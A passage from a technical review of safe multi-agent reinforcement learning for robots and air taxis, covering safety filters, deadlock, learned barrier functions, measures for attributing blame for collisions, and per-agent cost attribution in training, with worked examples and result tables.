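The filter also kept drones apart better than two alternatives when eight drones crossed between two lines in random order. Drones were too close to each other in 9.1% of recorded time steps with DG-PPO, which learns its own barrier function, and in 8.8% with a conventional barrier function. With the layered method, this never happened in 25 episodes, although that result is still compatible with it happening in up to about 11% of episodes. DG-PPO was at a disadvantage because it wasn't given a model of how the drones move.

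In a hardware test, three small drones had to fly through two shared waypoints before landing. They finished in 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. The second flight took longer because the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint, and that drone had to go round again. Each time comes from a single flight, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions that drones would normally have to sense themselves.

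In a harder test, Choi and colleagues simulated air taxis on eight routes merging into one corridor and, separately, 16 taxis at a crossing of two corridors. They ran 25 episodes per method.

| Test | Training | Mean travel time (s) | Time steps with taxis too close | Time steps with several neighbours in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | No filter or penalty | 675.6 | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merge | Filter, no penalty | 617.9 | 0.042% | 5.5% |
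| Merge | Filter and conflict penalty | 450.5 | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter or penalty | 987.4 | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter, no penalty | 780.5 | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and conflict penalty | 660.8 | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method cut travel time by a third in both tests but didn't eliminate near-collisions. At the crossing, their rate was almost the same as without safety training. In the merge, the method's conflict rate was higher than that of the policy trained without the filter, but because its trips were much shorter, the time in conflict per trip may have been similar, at roughly 14 seconds against 16. The results support the claim that learning makes filtered traffic more efficient, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes air taxis safe.

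### Filters that cause deadlock

A filter can keep every pair safe and still stop all of them from reaching their goals. The formula for a single correction in Autenrieb and Spiller's method shows how. If $r_{ij}$ points from robot $j$ to robot $i$, the filter changes the desired acceleration to

$$a_i=a_i^{\text{des}}+k\,r_{ij},\qquad k\ge 0$$

The correction always acts along the line between the two robots. When two robots meet exactly head-on, their motion and their corrections lie on the same line, so the filter never steers either one left or right. They can end up facing each other even with plenty of room on both sides. Dividing the limit unevenly doesn't help if both shares still allow only a slower approach.

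Lyu and colleagues added a keep-right rule to prevent deadlock in their place-swapping task, so the experiment doesn't show whether risk-based shares alone could have prevented it. Robots can't keep right in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, so one has to reverse. A filter that makes the smallest correction at each step doesn't plan such a long detour, so the reversal has to come from the policy or from a rule about who gives way.

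### When the barrier is a trained network

Choi and colleagues needed up to an hour on a graphics processor to calculate a barrier function for a pair of air taxis, and the calculation is infeasible for larger groups. A neural network can learn an approximation instead. In a graph barrier function, each robot is a node connected to its neighbours, and the network calculates a barrier value from these connections, so the same network can handle different numbers of robots.

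Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, train a policy for the task, then freeze it. A second network learns to output a barrier value and a correction to add to the policy's action. A conventional solver provides training examples by calculating the safe action in each recorded state. Training penalizes the network for departing from that action, for misclassifying safe and unsafe states, and for letting the barrier value fall too fast. After training, the network produces corrections without the solver.

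In tests of the method, agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks without coming too close to each other or to the edge.

| Method | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, with no safety constraint | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Graph barrier function | 3.3% | 82.9% |

The learned barrier greatly reduces violations with little loss of performance. Deng and colleagues claim zero violations and a theoretical guarantee, but their own reported violation rate of 3.3% contradicts this. It is also unclear what this rate measures, because their definition, one minus the share of landmarks covered, doesn't match the figures. They acknowledge that a poor underlying policy could trigger too many corrections and cause deadlock in narrow passages.

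The guarantee fails because the proof requires the barrier rule to hold in every safe state, while training only reduces violations in the states it samples. Even if each step had an independent 99.9% chance of satisfying the rule, 18% of 200-step episodes would contain at least one violation. A violation does not always lead to a collision, but the proof no longer rules one out.

Solving the filter's optimisation problem at every step restores part of the guarantee, because the chosen action then satisfies the inequality exactly. But this ensures safety only if the learned barrier function is valid, and proving that for a trained network is still an open research problem, according to Choi and colleagues. They compute their own barrier function numerically from a known model, so the pairwise guarantee holds even though the policy is a neural network. It still depends on an accurate model,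 sufficiently frequent corrections and a partner that does its share to avoid a collision.

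## Measuring who caused a collision

If two robots collide and each had a fixed share of the responsibility for avoiding it, an investigator can check which of them did less than its share. Most learned systems have no such shares, so someone has to assign blame afterward, and there can be more than one answer to who caused the collision.

Suppose a robot stops at a crossing, as the traffic rules require, and a second robot drives into it from behind. The second robot caused the collision, which wouldn't have happened if it had stopped too. The first could have prevented the collision by driving on, provided the crossing was clear, but it was not at fault because it obeyed the rule. A robot whose brakes fail causes a collision it can't prevent. A robot that crashes while its lights are broken is at fault under a rule that may have nothing to do with the crash.

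Each of these judgements compares what a robot did with something else it might have done, called its reference action. When people judge cause, the reference action is often the one they would normally expect. When they judge whether the robot could have prevented the crash, it is the safest action available, and when they judge fault, it is the action the rule prescribes.

### Leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf

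Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ robots, and let $v(S)$ be the cost when the robots in group $S$ take their actual actions and the others take their reference actions. Leave-one-out blame is the amount by which the cost falls when only robot $i$ switches to its reference action:

$$b_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint cost, starts with every robot on its reference action. The robots then switch to their actual actions one at a time in random order, and each is blamed for the rise in cost when it switches. A robot's Shapley value is its average blame over all possible orders. The Banzhaf index averages the same rise over all possible groups of other robots that might already have switched, counting each group equally. Both have the form

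$$b_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} w_S\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

with $w_S=|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$ for Shapley and $w_S=1/2^{\,n-1}$ for Banzhaf.

Suppose two robots enter the same free cell, the crash costs 1, and the reference action is Wait. Either robot could have prevented the crash by waiting, so leave-one-out gives each a blame of 1, and the total of 2 is more than the crash cost. The Shapley value starts with both robots waiting and switches them to entering one at a time. The second switch causes the crash, and each robot is second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. The Banzhaf index also gives each robot 1/2.

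Now suppose three robots enter the cell, and any two are enough to cause a crash. If one had waited, the other two would still have crashed, so leave-one-out gives all three a blame of 0. Under Shapley, the second robot to switch causes the crash, and each robot is second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. Under Banzhaf, there are four possible groups of the other two robots, including the empty group. Adding a robot causes the crash only in the two groups that contain exactly one robot, so each robot gets 1/2 and the total is 1.5.

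These results also depend on how the designer counts the cost. If the cost is the number of colliding pairs, it is 3 with three entrants and 1 with two. With three entrants, each one's leave-one-out blame is then 2 instead of 0, while Shapley and Banzhaf both give each entrant 1.

Leave-one-out requires by far the least computation. For ten robots, it needs 11 values of $v$, while an exact Shapley or Banzhaf calculation generally needs all 1,024.

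### Right of way moves the blame

Suppose both robots at the crossing go and crash, but the western robot has right of way. Its reference action is now Go instead of Wait, while the southern robot's is still Wait. Switching the western robot to its reference action changes nothing because it was already going, so its blame is 0 under all three measures. Switching the southern robot to Wait prevents the crash, so its blame is 1.

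The robots did the same thing as before, and only the standard of comparison changed. The western robot could still have prevented the crash by waiting, but a blame of 0 doesn't show this.

Reference actions also have to be safe in combination. If Go were the reference action for both robots, they would crash even when both took it. All the differences would be zero, so neither robot would receive any blame.

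### What a fair measure requires

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide blame for a team's average performance instead of for one crash. The total to be divided is the team's loss

$$\Delta=J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^b)$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the best return the team could achieve and $J(\pi^b)$ is its return under its current policies. For a group $S$, $\Delta_S$ is the return that the group could recover by changing its own policies while the others keep theirs. The comparison is therefore with the best available policy, not with a fixed action such as Wait. They examine several requirements:

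| Requirement | Meaning | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame is at most $\Delta$ | No | Yes | No |
| Efficiency | Total blame equals $\Delta$ | No | Yes | No |
| Rationality | No group receives more blame than $\Delta_S$ | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | Agents that contribute equally to the loss receive equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance | An agent that makes no difference to any group receives no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
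| Contribution monotonicity | Blame depends only on the agent's contributions to each group, and doesn't fall when they rise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent's blame doesn't rise when it adopts a policy that is at least as good for the team, with the others' policies fixed | Yes | No | No |

It is provably impossible for a blame measure to satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. The Shapley value satisfies the first three, so it fails the fourth.

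For example, suppose a robot can take a short aisle or a detour. The short aisle gives the team a reward of 5 if the robot's partner stays out of it and 1 if the partner is in the way. The detour gives a reward of 2 whatever the partner does. If the partner always gets in the way, the robot should take the detour.

When the robot takes the detour, the team earns 2 and its loss is 3. The robot gains nothing if it changes its policy first, but gains 3 by using the short aisle if the partner has already cleared it. Its Shapley blame is the average of these gains, 1.5. When the robot takes the short aisle, the team earns only 1. The robot gains 1 by switching to the detour if it changes first, and nothing if it changes second, because it is already in the right aisle. Its blame is then 0.5. The robot can cut its blame by two thirds by making the team's result worse, because Shapley blame is lower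 for an action that would have been right with a better partner.

Leave-one-out correctly gives the robot less blame for the detour (0) than for the short aisle (1), but it fails when several agents have to change at once, as in the crash with three entrants. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. It takes what each possible group could recover, divides this equally among the group's members who matter to the outcome, and averages over all groups. In the aisle example, the robot's blame is 0.5 for the detour and 1 for the short aisle, so the robot has the right incentive. However, average participation often assigns less blame than the full loss, and it satisfies performance monotonicity only for policy changes that don't change which agents matter.

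One experiment tested whether blame measures give an agent an incentive to model other agents accurately. In a grid world, one agent steered and a second could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent planned with a model of the first, and the experimenters varied how accurate that model was. Leave-one-out and average participation assigned the second agent the least blame when its model was correct. Shapley and Banzhaf did not, so an agent trying to minimize its blame under either of those measures would do better to act on a wrong belief.

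In another experiment, four agents repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower level. The team earned 1 if at least $m$ agents chose the lower level and lost 1 otherwise, and all four always chose the upper one. From the definitions, the total blame as a multiple of the loss is:

| Agents that must change ($m$) | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
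| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

Their experiment showed the same pattern. Such results follow from the definitions, so they illustrate the measures' properties but don't show which measure people would consider fair.

An investigator often has to estimate the agents' policies from their behaviour, and errors in the estimates can put blame on the wrong agent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore require that uncertainty about the policies never raise an agent's blame. They name this requirement after the jurist Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. In their tests, Shapley values based on a single best estimate typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with uncertainty. Assigning the lowest blame compatible with the evidence avoided this but left more of the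 loss unassigned.

### The causes of one particular crash

Average performance can't explain why two robots crashed in a particular episode. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) replays a single episode with the same random events but changes one or more actions, then lets the agents respond according to their policies.

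The simplest test is to look for a but-for cause, a set of actions without which the crash wouldn't have happened. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it passes the test. When two robots enter a cell, each robot's Go is a but-for cause by itself. When three enter, no single action is a but-for cause, but every pair of actions is.

A common definition by Chockler and Halpern sets an agent's degree of responsibility to its share of the actions in a cause, or to its largest share if it appears in several causes. Each agent is then fully responsible in the case with two entrants and has a responsibility of 1/2 in the case with three. These figures happen to match leave-one-out for two entrants and Banzhaf for three.

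The Halpern–Pearl definition extends the but-for test by letting the investigator hold some other actions fixed as they actually happened. This can give odd results when agents react to one another. Suppose a robot enters the left of two aisles, and a hostile robot determined to ram it follows. If we send the first robot into the right aisle but keep the hostile one in the left, there is no crash, so the first robot's choice counts as a cause. But the hostile robot would have followed it into either aisle. Triantafyllou and colleagues use an equivalent story about a poisoner and a bodyguard, and argue that the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. Leave-one-out has the same weakness if it holds the other agents' recorded actions fixed.

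Letting agents react causes a different problem for the but-for test. Suppose a robot's policy is to drop a crate in a doorway at step 1 or, if it hasn't done so, at step 2. It drops the crate at step 1, and a cart hits the crate at step 3. Changing only step 1 doesn't prevent the crash, because the robot would then drop the crate at step 2. Under the test, the cause is therefore both dropping the crate at step 1 and, absurdly, not dropping one at step 2.

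Triantafyllou and colleagues correct both problems by looking at the information behind each action:

1. They find a but-for cause, letting all the agents react.
2. For each action in it, they check whether the agent would have had the same information in the changed episode.
3. If so, the action is part of the actual cause. If not, it is only a condition that the investigator has to hold fixed.

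Dropping the crate at step 1 is the cause. The robot's action at step 2 is only a condition, because the robot would have known then that the doorway was still clear.

The new method also changes how responsibility is calculated. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the robot with the crate is only half responsible, because preventing the crash requires controlling two of its actions. A robot that would have tried only once is fully responsible. The new method makes both robots fully responsible, so an agent can't reduce its responsibility by being more persistent.

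One experiment tested the definitions on Goofspiel, a card game. In one configuration, the agents took 12 actions in total, and in most of its games at least two actions that the Halpern–Pearl definition counted as causes failed the information check. The maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting for the problems ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. The choice of definition matters, although the experiment didn't involve collisions.

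Every replay also depends on assumptions about chance. Suppose a robot skidded while turning, and the replay tests whether it would also have skidded while braking. The result can differ between a model in which an icy patch affects both manoeuvres and one in which each skid is independent. Both models can predict the same skid rates, so data on how often robots skid can't show which is right.

### Effects that pass through other robots

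An early action can lead to a later crash by changing the environment or by changing what others do. Suppose a robot spills water, and a second robot drives through the puddle while swerving towards a third. If the spill raises the risk that the second and third robots collide from 2% to 30%, its total effect is 28 percentage points.

To separate the two routes, we can replay the episode with the spill but make the second robot act as it would have on a dry floor. If the risk is then 12%, the wet floor accounts for 10 points and the swerve for the other 18. We could also start with the swerve. If swerving on a dry floor gives a risk of 15%, the swerve accounts for 13 points and the wet floor for 15. The two answers differ because 5 points arise only when the second robot swerves on a wet floor. Any method that splits an effect over time has to decide how to assign such interactions. If several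 robots react to the spill, the Shapley value can divide the effect of their reactions among them.

### Taking away another robot's options

A driver who forces others to brake has affected them even if nobody crashes. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, measure this effect by counting the safe moves that one agent leaves another. The measure, FeAR, works as follows on a grid:

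1. Count the moves that agent $j$ could make without a collision, given what the others actually did. Call this $n_j$.
2. Replace agent $i$'s action with its reference action, which the paper calls its *move de rigueur*, and count again. Call this $n_j^{\text{ref}}$.
3. Calculate the reduction as a share of the second count:

$$\text{FeAR}_{i,j}=\frac{n_j^{\text{ref}}-n_j}{n_j^{\text{ref}}}$$

The full formula avoids division by zero and keeps the result between −1 and 1. A positive value means agent $i$ was assertive, and a negative value means it was courteous. A value of 1 means agent $i$ left agent $j$ with no safe move.

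In one example, each agent can stay put or move up to four cells in any of four directions. Two agents in a lane move one cell towards each other and collide. If the first had stayed put, the second would have had six safe moves. It has only five, so the first agent's FeAR is 1/6, or 0.17. The second agent's move cuts the first's safe moves from four to three, so its FeAR is 1/4, or 0.25. Although both moved one cell, the second agent scores higher because the first had fewer safe moves to begin with.

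The choice of reference action can also change the sign of an agent's FeAR. When the first agent moves one cell towards the second, its FeAR is 0.17 if the reference action is to stay put. If the reference action is to move two cells in that direction, its FeAR is −0.25, because moving only one cell leaves the second agent five safe moves instead of four. George and colleagues require the reference actions to be collision-free when everyone follows them, so Go cannot be the reference action for both robots at a crossing.

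FeAR does not depend on what the affected agent does. In one intersection example, an agent is caught between a car approaching from behind and another crossing in front. The two cars score 0.7 and 0.6 towards the agent whether it hits either car or escapes. The measure can therefore identify near misses, but it doesn't divide the cost of a crash among the agents. It also covers only a single moment, so it doesn't show who created the dangerous situation.

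### From cells to accelerations

A real vehicle has infinitely many possible moves, so the safe ones can't be counted. For this continuous case, *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) describes each action as an acceleration with a strength and a direction, held constant over a short time window. The method divides the possible accelerations into small blocks, simulates the resulting paths and marks a block as safe only if none of its accelerations leads to a collision. The total size of the safe blocks replaces the count of safe moves.

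In the examples, the reference action is usually to keep the same speed and direction. When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, it removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe accelerations, so the robot's FeAR is 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10% more safe accelerations, so the pedestrian's FeAR is −0.1.

Driving faster isn't always assertive. In an example with two agents on crossing paths, one scores −0.2 for accelerating, because it clears the way sooner, and 0.1 for slowing down. Two agents that accelerate past each other on paths that never cross score 0.2 and 0.1, whereas a measure that records only crashes would give both zero.

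Like leave-one-out, FeAR fails when two agents do the same harm. If two agents close in on a third that has stopped between them, the third has no safe acceleration left. It still has none if either of the two is removed, so both score 0. George and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the responsibility of groups in such cases.

### Groups that close off the same moves

*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) presents the group version, which replaces the actions of a whole group at once and applies the same formula. In the example with three entrants, each robot has two options, Go and Wait. Go is unsafe for the third robot if either of the others goes, so one of them waiting alone has no effect. If both wait, the third robot has two safe options instead of one, which gives the pair a FeAR of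 0.5.

To find out which agents matter, an algorithm sorts them into tiers for each affected agent:

1. It sets aside all agents whose individual FeAR is negative.
2. It puts agents with a positive individual FeAR in the first tier.
3. It then tries pairs, triples and larger groups of the remaining agents, and adds the smallest groups that reduce the affected agent's options.
4. It repeats the search with everyone already found included. An agent that reduces options only in combination with them goes in a lower tier.

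George and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that drove through a group of seven pedestrians and hit four. Individual FeAR showed the robot as assertive towards three of the seven, including only two of the four it had hit. The group version showed it as assertive towards all seven.

They then compared the tiers with rankings based on Shapley values of the group scores. The rank correlations were between 0.93 and 1, where 1 means complete agreement, while individual FeAR's correlation with the Shapley ranking fell as low as 0.22. This supports using the algorithm as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that group FeAR measures responsibility correctly, because the tiers and the Shapley rankings came from the same group scores. In further simulations with eight agents, group FeAR found the most additional assertive agents when the agents were close together and crossed an intersection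 aggressively.

The tiers rank agents but don't set penalties. George and colleagues suggest using Shapley values to set them once the algorithm has found the assertive agents.

### Explaining a recorded crash

A crash investigator usually has one recording and doesn't know what the drivers intended. The method that Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Who is Responsible?* works from such a recording, together with a model of how the vehicles move and a definition of the unsafe states. For every step before the crash:

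1. It picks a group of agents and gives them the safest available actions at that step, while the others repeat their recorded actions.
2. It assumes that everyone behaves as safely as possible from the next step on, and calculates the probability of a crash.
3. It repeats this for every group.

The method adds up the probabilities over all steps, uses the Shapley value to divide the total among the agents, and scales the shares so that they sum to 1.

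This helps with the problem of momentum, because blame goes to the moment when the crash became unavoidable. The two robots drive towards each other in a narrow aisle at 2 metres per second each, need 1 metre each to stop and make ten decisions a second. If both drive on at a gap of 2.5 metres, the gap shrinks to 2.1 metres, where they can still avoid a crash, but only if both brake immediately. If they drive on again, the gap falls to 1.7 metres and they can no longer stop in time. All the blame therefore falls on the decision at 2.1 metres, half on each robot, even though the impact comes later.

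The method requires a calculation for every group of agents, so Niu and colleagues also offer a faster version. It first identifies agents that could have lowered the crash probability at some step by changing their own action while the others repeated theirs, then divides the blame among only those agents. In the aisle example, it identifies neither robot. At 2.1 metres, neither could have prevented the crash by braking alone, and at every other step, changing one robot's action makes no difference. The faster version has the same weakness as leave-one-out, although the full method does not.

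Niu and colleagues applied the method to simulations based on three crashes in US government records. In one, a car hit a pedestrian standing still, and in another, a car making a U-turn hit an oncoming car. These examples help check whether the results seem reasonable, but they can't establish the right division of blame.

### Fault under a driving rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the driving convention proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, assigns blame without replaying events. A driver who breaks its rules on safe distance and evasive response is responsible if a collision follows.

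In a simplified version of the distance rule, two cars travel at 20 metres per second. The one in front can slow by 8 metres per second every second and stop in 25 metres. The driver behind has one second to react, covers 20 metres in that time, and must then slow by at least 4 metres per second every second, which takes up to another 50 metres. The car behind may therefore need 70 metres to stop, so its driver should leave a gap of at least 45 metres. If the gap was only 30 metres when the front car started braking, the driver behind is at fault for a collision.

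George and colleagues ask who would be responsible if an automated car braked sharply for a child and another car ran into the back of it. Under the distance rule, the driver behind is responsible. Under FeAR, the braking car can also have some causal responsibility, because it removes some of the other driver's options. In one of the continuous examples, a car that brakes lightly scores 0.2 towards a car accelerating behind it, and the accelerating car scores 0.5 towards the braking car. A designer could avoid blaming the braking car by making braking for a child its reference action.

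It is easy to check whether a driver broke a rule, but a driver can break a rule without causing the crash. Suppose a car cuts in so closely that the driver behind could not avoid a collision by braking, and that driver also brakes half a second later than the rule requires. Both drivers broke the rule, but only the cutting in affected whether they collided. George and colleagues also object that human drivers may not know the prescribed response or be able to carry it out.

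### Where the measures disagree

Almost every measure gives different results for the crossing and the cell with three entrants. In both cases, each robot chooses between Go and Wait, and all of them choose Go. A robot's reference action is Wait unless it has right of way.

| Measure | What it needs to know | Two enter | Three enter, any two suffice | Two enter, western has right of way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
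| Leave-one-out | Reference actions, and the cost if each robot alone changes | 1 each | 0 each | West 0, south 1 |
| Shapley | Reference actions, and the cost if any group changes | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | West 0, south 1 |
| Banzhaf | The same as Shapley | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | West 0, south 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility, with but-for causes | Everyone's policy and the episode's random events | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1 each |
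| Individual FeAR, towards each other robot | Reference actions and everyone's possible moves | 0.5 each | 0 each | West 0, south 0.5 |
| Niu and colleagues' full method | A recording, a model of movement and the unsafe states | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 1/2 each |
| Driving rule | The rule and whether each robot followed it | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | South at fault |

In the last case, the southern robot ignored the western robot's right of way, yet two of the measures still treat both robots alike. They depend on whether a robot could have prevented the crash by acting differently, and the western robot could have waited. This is useful to an engineer who wants to know every way the crash could have been avoided, but an insurer would more likely want the southern robot to bear the whole cost.

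The results for three entrants matter most for penalties. If a designer penalized each robot by its leave-one-out blame, no robot would be penalized for that crash, while Banzhaf penalties would total 1.5 times the cost of the crash. Shapley penalties add up to exactly the cost, but as the short aisle shows, a robot can sometimes lower its penalty by doing worse, which could become a problem when designers use blame to train the robots.

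## Using blame to train the agents

Suppose two robots collide at a crossing while a third drives down an aisle on the far side of the warehouse. With one shared cost, all three get the same correction, so the third robot may learn to avoid a turn that did not contribute to the crash.

These errors in the shared cost cancel over enough episodes, because the crash is equally likely whichever way the third robot turns, but in a small batch they often don't. If the third robot turns left half the time and a batch contains two crashes, there is a 50% chance that it turned the same way both times, and the algorithm then treats that turn as dangerous.

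Penalizing each robot only for its own collisions avoids much of this noise, but this requires that each violation clearly belong to particular robots. If three robots push a heavy package into a shelf, none of them has hit anything itself, so the algorithm has to work out how much each push contributed to the collision.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

Researchers first tackled this problem for rewards. A difference reward compares the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had taken a default action $c_i$ instead:

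$$D_i=r(s,a)-r\big(s,(a_{-i},c_i)\big)$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* traces difference rewards to papers by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001 and Agogino and Tumer in 2004. The difference reward is leave-one-out blame with the sign reversed, so the distant robot receives 0. The second term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so an action that raises the agent's difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount.

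Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out two practical problems. The designer has to choose the default action, which is often unclear, and the algorithm usually has to run an extra simulation for every agent. Their method, COMA, avoids both with a critic that estimates the team's return $Q$ from the state and the joint action. It compares an agent's action with the average over the actions that the agent's own policy might have chosen:

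$$A_i=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i')\,Q\big(s,(a_{-i},a_i')\big)$$

Suppose the two robots at the crossing meet once and each goes with probability 0.5. The team earns 1 if exactly one goes, −5 if both go and 0 if neither does, for an average of −0.75. When both go, an algorithm that compares the −5 with this average gives every robot a signal of −4.25, including the one in the distant aisle. COMA gives the western robot a baseline of −2, the average of the −5 the team earned and the 1 it would have earned if that robot had waited, so the robot's signal is −3. The same calculation gives the southern robot −3 and the distant robot 0, because the team would have earned −5 whatever the distant robot did.

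COMA reduces the noise without changing what the agents learn on average, because an agent's baseline does not depend on the action it took. The baseline also takes little compute, because the critic receives the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the remaining agent. With ten robots and five actions each, the critic has five outputs per robot instead of one for every joint action.

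COMA uses the agent's own policy as the reference, so the more consistently an agent takes a dangerous action, the less the signal discourages it. For example, a robot that always goes has a baseline of −5 when the other robot also goes, so its signal is 0 even though it crashes. Foerster and colleagues kept some random exploration throughout training, which limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

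Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles on four maps, with 35 training runs per method. COMA won 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% of battles on the four maps, while a version with a similar central critic but an ordinary baseline won 83%, 71%, 76% and 39%. This is good evidence that individual credit helps a team learn, though the task was winning fights rather than avoiding collisions.

The formula would work equally well with a critic trained on cost. But crashes become rare as the agents improve, and a critic needs examples of crashes to learn which joint actions cause them. If the designer knows the equations of motion, an algorithm can calculate each agent's influence directly.

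### Tracing a violation back through the physics

*SafeDiSTL* deals with cases like the shared package, which three robots push towards a goal with an obstacle in the way. To get round the obstacle, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forwards. Penalising all three equally trains them all to change their actions, which can leave them deadlocked.

The method assigns blame as follows:

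1. The designer writes the safety rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. If the package must always keep clear of obstacles, the episode's safety margin is the smallest clearance at any step, measured from the required distance. A negative margin means that the team broke the rule.
2. At each step, the algorithm records a cost only if the violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. The cost is the increase.
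3. It differentiates a smoothed version of the safety margin through the equations of motion. This gives each agent a sensitivity at each step, which measures how much the episode's margin would change if that agent had acted slightly differently and everyone else had acted as recorded.
4. It divides the step's cost in proportion to the sizes of the agents' sensitivities.

If the package is 2, 5, 3 and 8 millimetres inside the forbidden zone at successive steps, the costs are 2, 3, 0 and 3, which add up to the worst violation, 8. Adding up the violations themselves would give 18 and would penalize the team at every step the package stayed in the zone.

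For $N$ agents with sensitivities $z_i$, a cost increase of $\Delta c$ gives agent $i$ an attributed cost of

$$\tilde c_i=N\,\Delta c\,\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}$$

Suppose three agents have sensitivities of 3, 1 and 1, and the cost rises by 0.6. Their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, so their attributed costs are 1.08, 0.36 and 0.36. The mean is 0.6, as it would be if each agent received the full team cost. The algorithm also uses the undivided team cost to update the Lagrange multiplier, so attribution changes each agent's share of the penalty but not how the team's cost is compared with its limit.

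The sensitivities measure how much an agent influences the outcome, but not in which direction. A robot that pushes the package away from a shelf can get the same share as one that pushes it towards the shelf, because a small change in either push would move the package by the same amount. The method therefore comes closer to finding who could have changed the outcome than who was at fault. This can still help training, because an agent with a lot of influence gets a strong signal about which of its actions reduce the cost, and an agent with none doesn't get a penalty for a cost it couldn't affect.

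When two identical robots collide, the distance between them is equally sensitive to each robot's acceleration. SafeDiSTL would therefore spare the distant robot but split the cost about equally between the two that collided, even if one had stopped and the other had driven into it.

The algorithm divides each cost using the sensitivities of the actions taken at that step, so an early mistake doesn't increase a robot's share. If one robot drove too fast but both are braking when they collide, their shares depend on their influence while braking. The agents get a signal about earlier actions only through their cost critics, which learn to predict the costs that follow from a situation.

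Unlike COMA's baseline, dividing the cost this way changes the average direction of the policy update. *SafeDiSTL* acknowledges that preserving the total cost does not make the update an unbiased estimate of the original one. The designer accepts some bias in exchange for a clearer signal, and only experiments can show whether that is worthwhile.

### Equal and unequal blame for the same cost

In the transport experiment, three agents pushed a package past one, two or three round obstacles. The package was 50 times as heavy as each agent. A safe success meant that the agents delivered the package without coming closer than 2 centimetres to an obstacle. Each method had six training runs, and each trained policy was tested from the same 500 starting positions in each setting.

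With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL achieved safe success in 35.6% of episodes, compared with 8.8% for MAPPO, which does not account for safety, and 7.0% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate fell to 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of blame. MAPPO-Lagrangian received a cost for the depth of the violation at every step, while SafeDiSTL received one only when the worst violation increased. MAPPO-Lagrangian also trained a separate network for each agent, whereas SafeDiSTL trained one network on the experience of all three. An appendix gives a fairer comparison with two versions that use SafeDiSTL's cost and shared network but blame every agent equally. One adjusts the multiplier in fixed steps and the other uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step size.

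| Task and measure | MAPPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal blame, fixed steps | Equal blame, Adam | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle: safe success | 8.8% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 5.6% | 35.6% |
| Transport, two obstacles: safe success | 2.5% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 16.2% |
| Transport, three obstacles: safe success | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Navigation: safe success | 0.8% | 32.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 43.9% |
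| Traffic: completed trips relative to MAPPO | 100% | 42.5% | 78.6% | 100.2% | 71.4% |

With one obstacle, dividing the blame by influence raised safe success from at most 5.6% to 35.6%. Most of the gain came from more deliveries rather than fewer violations. Under equal blame with fixed steps, the package stayed clear of the obstacle in 74.4% of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5%. With SafeDiSTL, it stayed clear in 82.0% and reached the goal in 42.2%. Under equal blame, the agents evidently learned to avoid the obstacle by hardly delivering anything, much as they would under an oversized collision penalty.

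With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL was less safe than equal blame. It kept the package clear of the obstacles in 17.4% of episodes, while equal blame with fixed steps did so in 62.2% but never delivered a package. SafeDiSTL had a slightly higher rate of safe success because its agents moved more.

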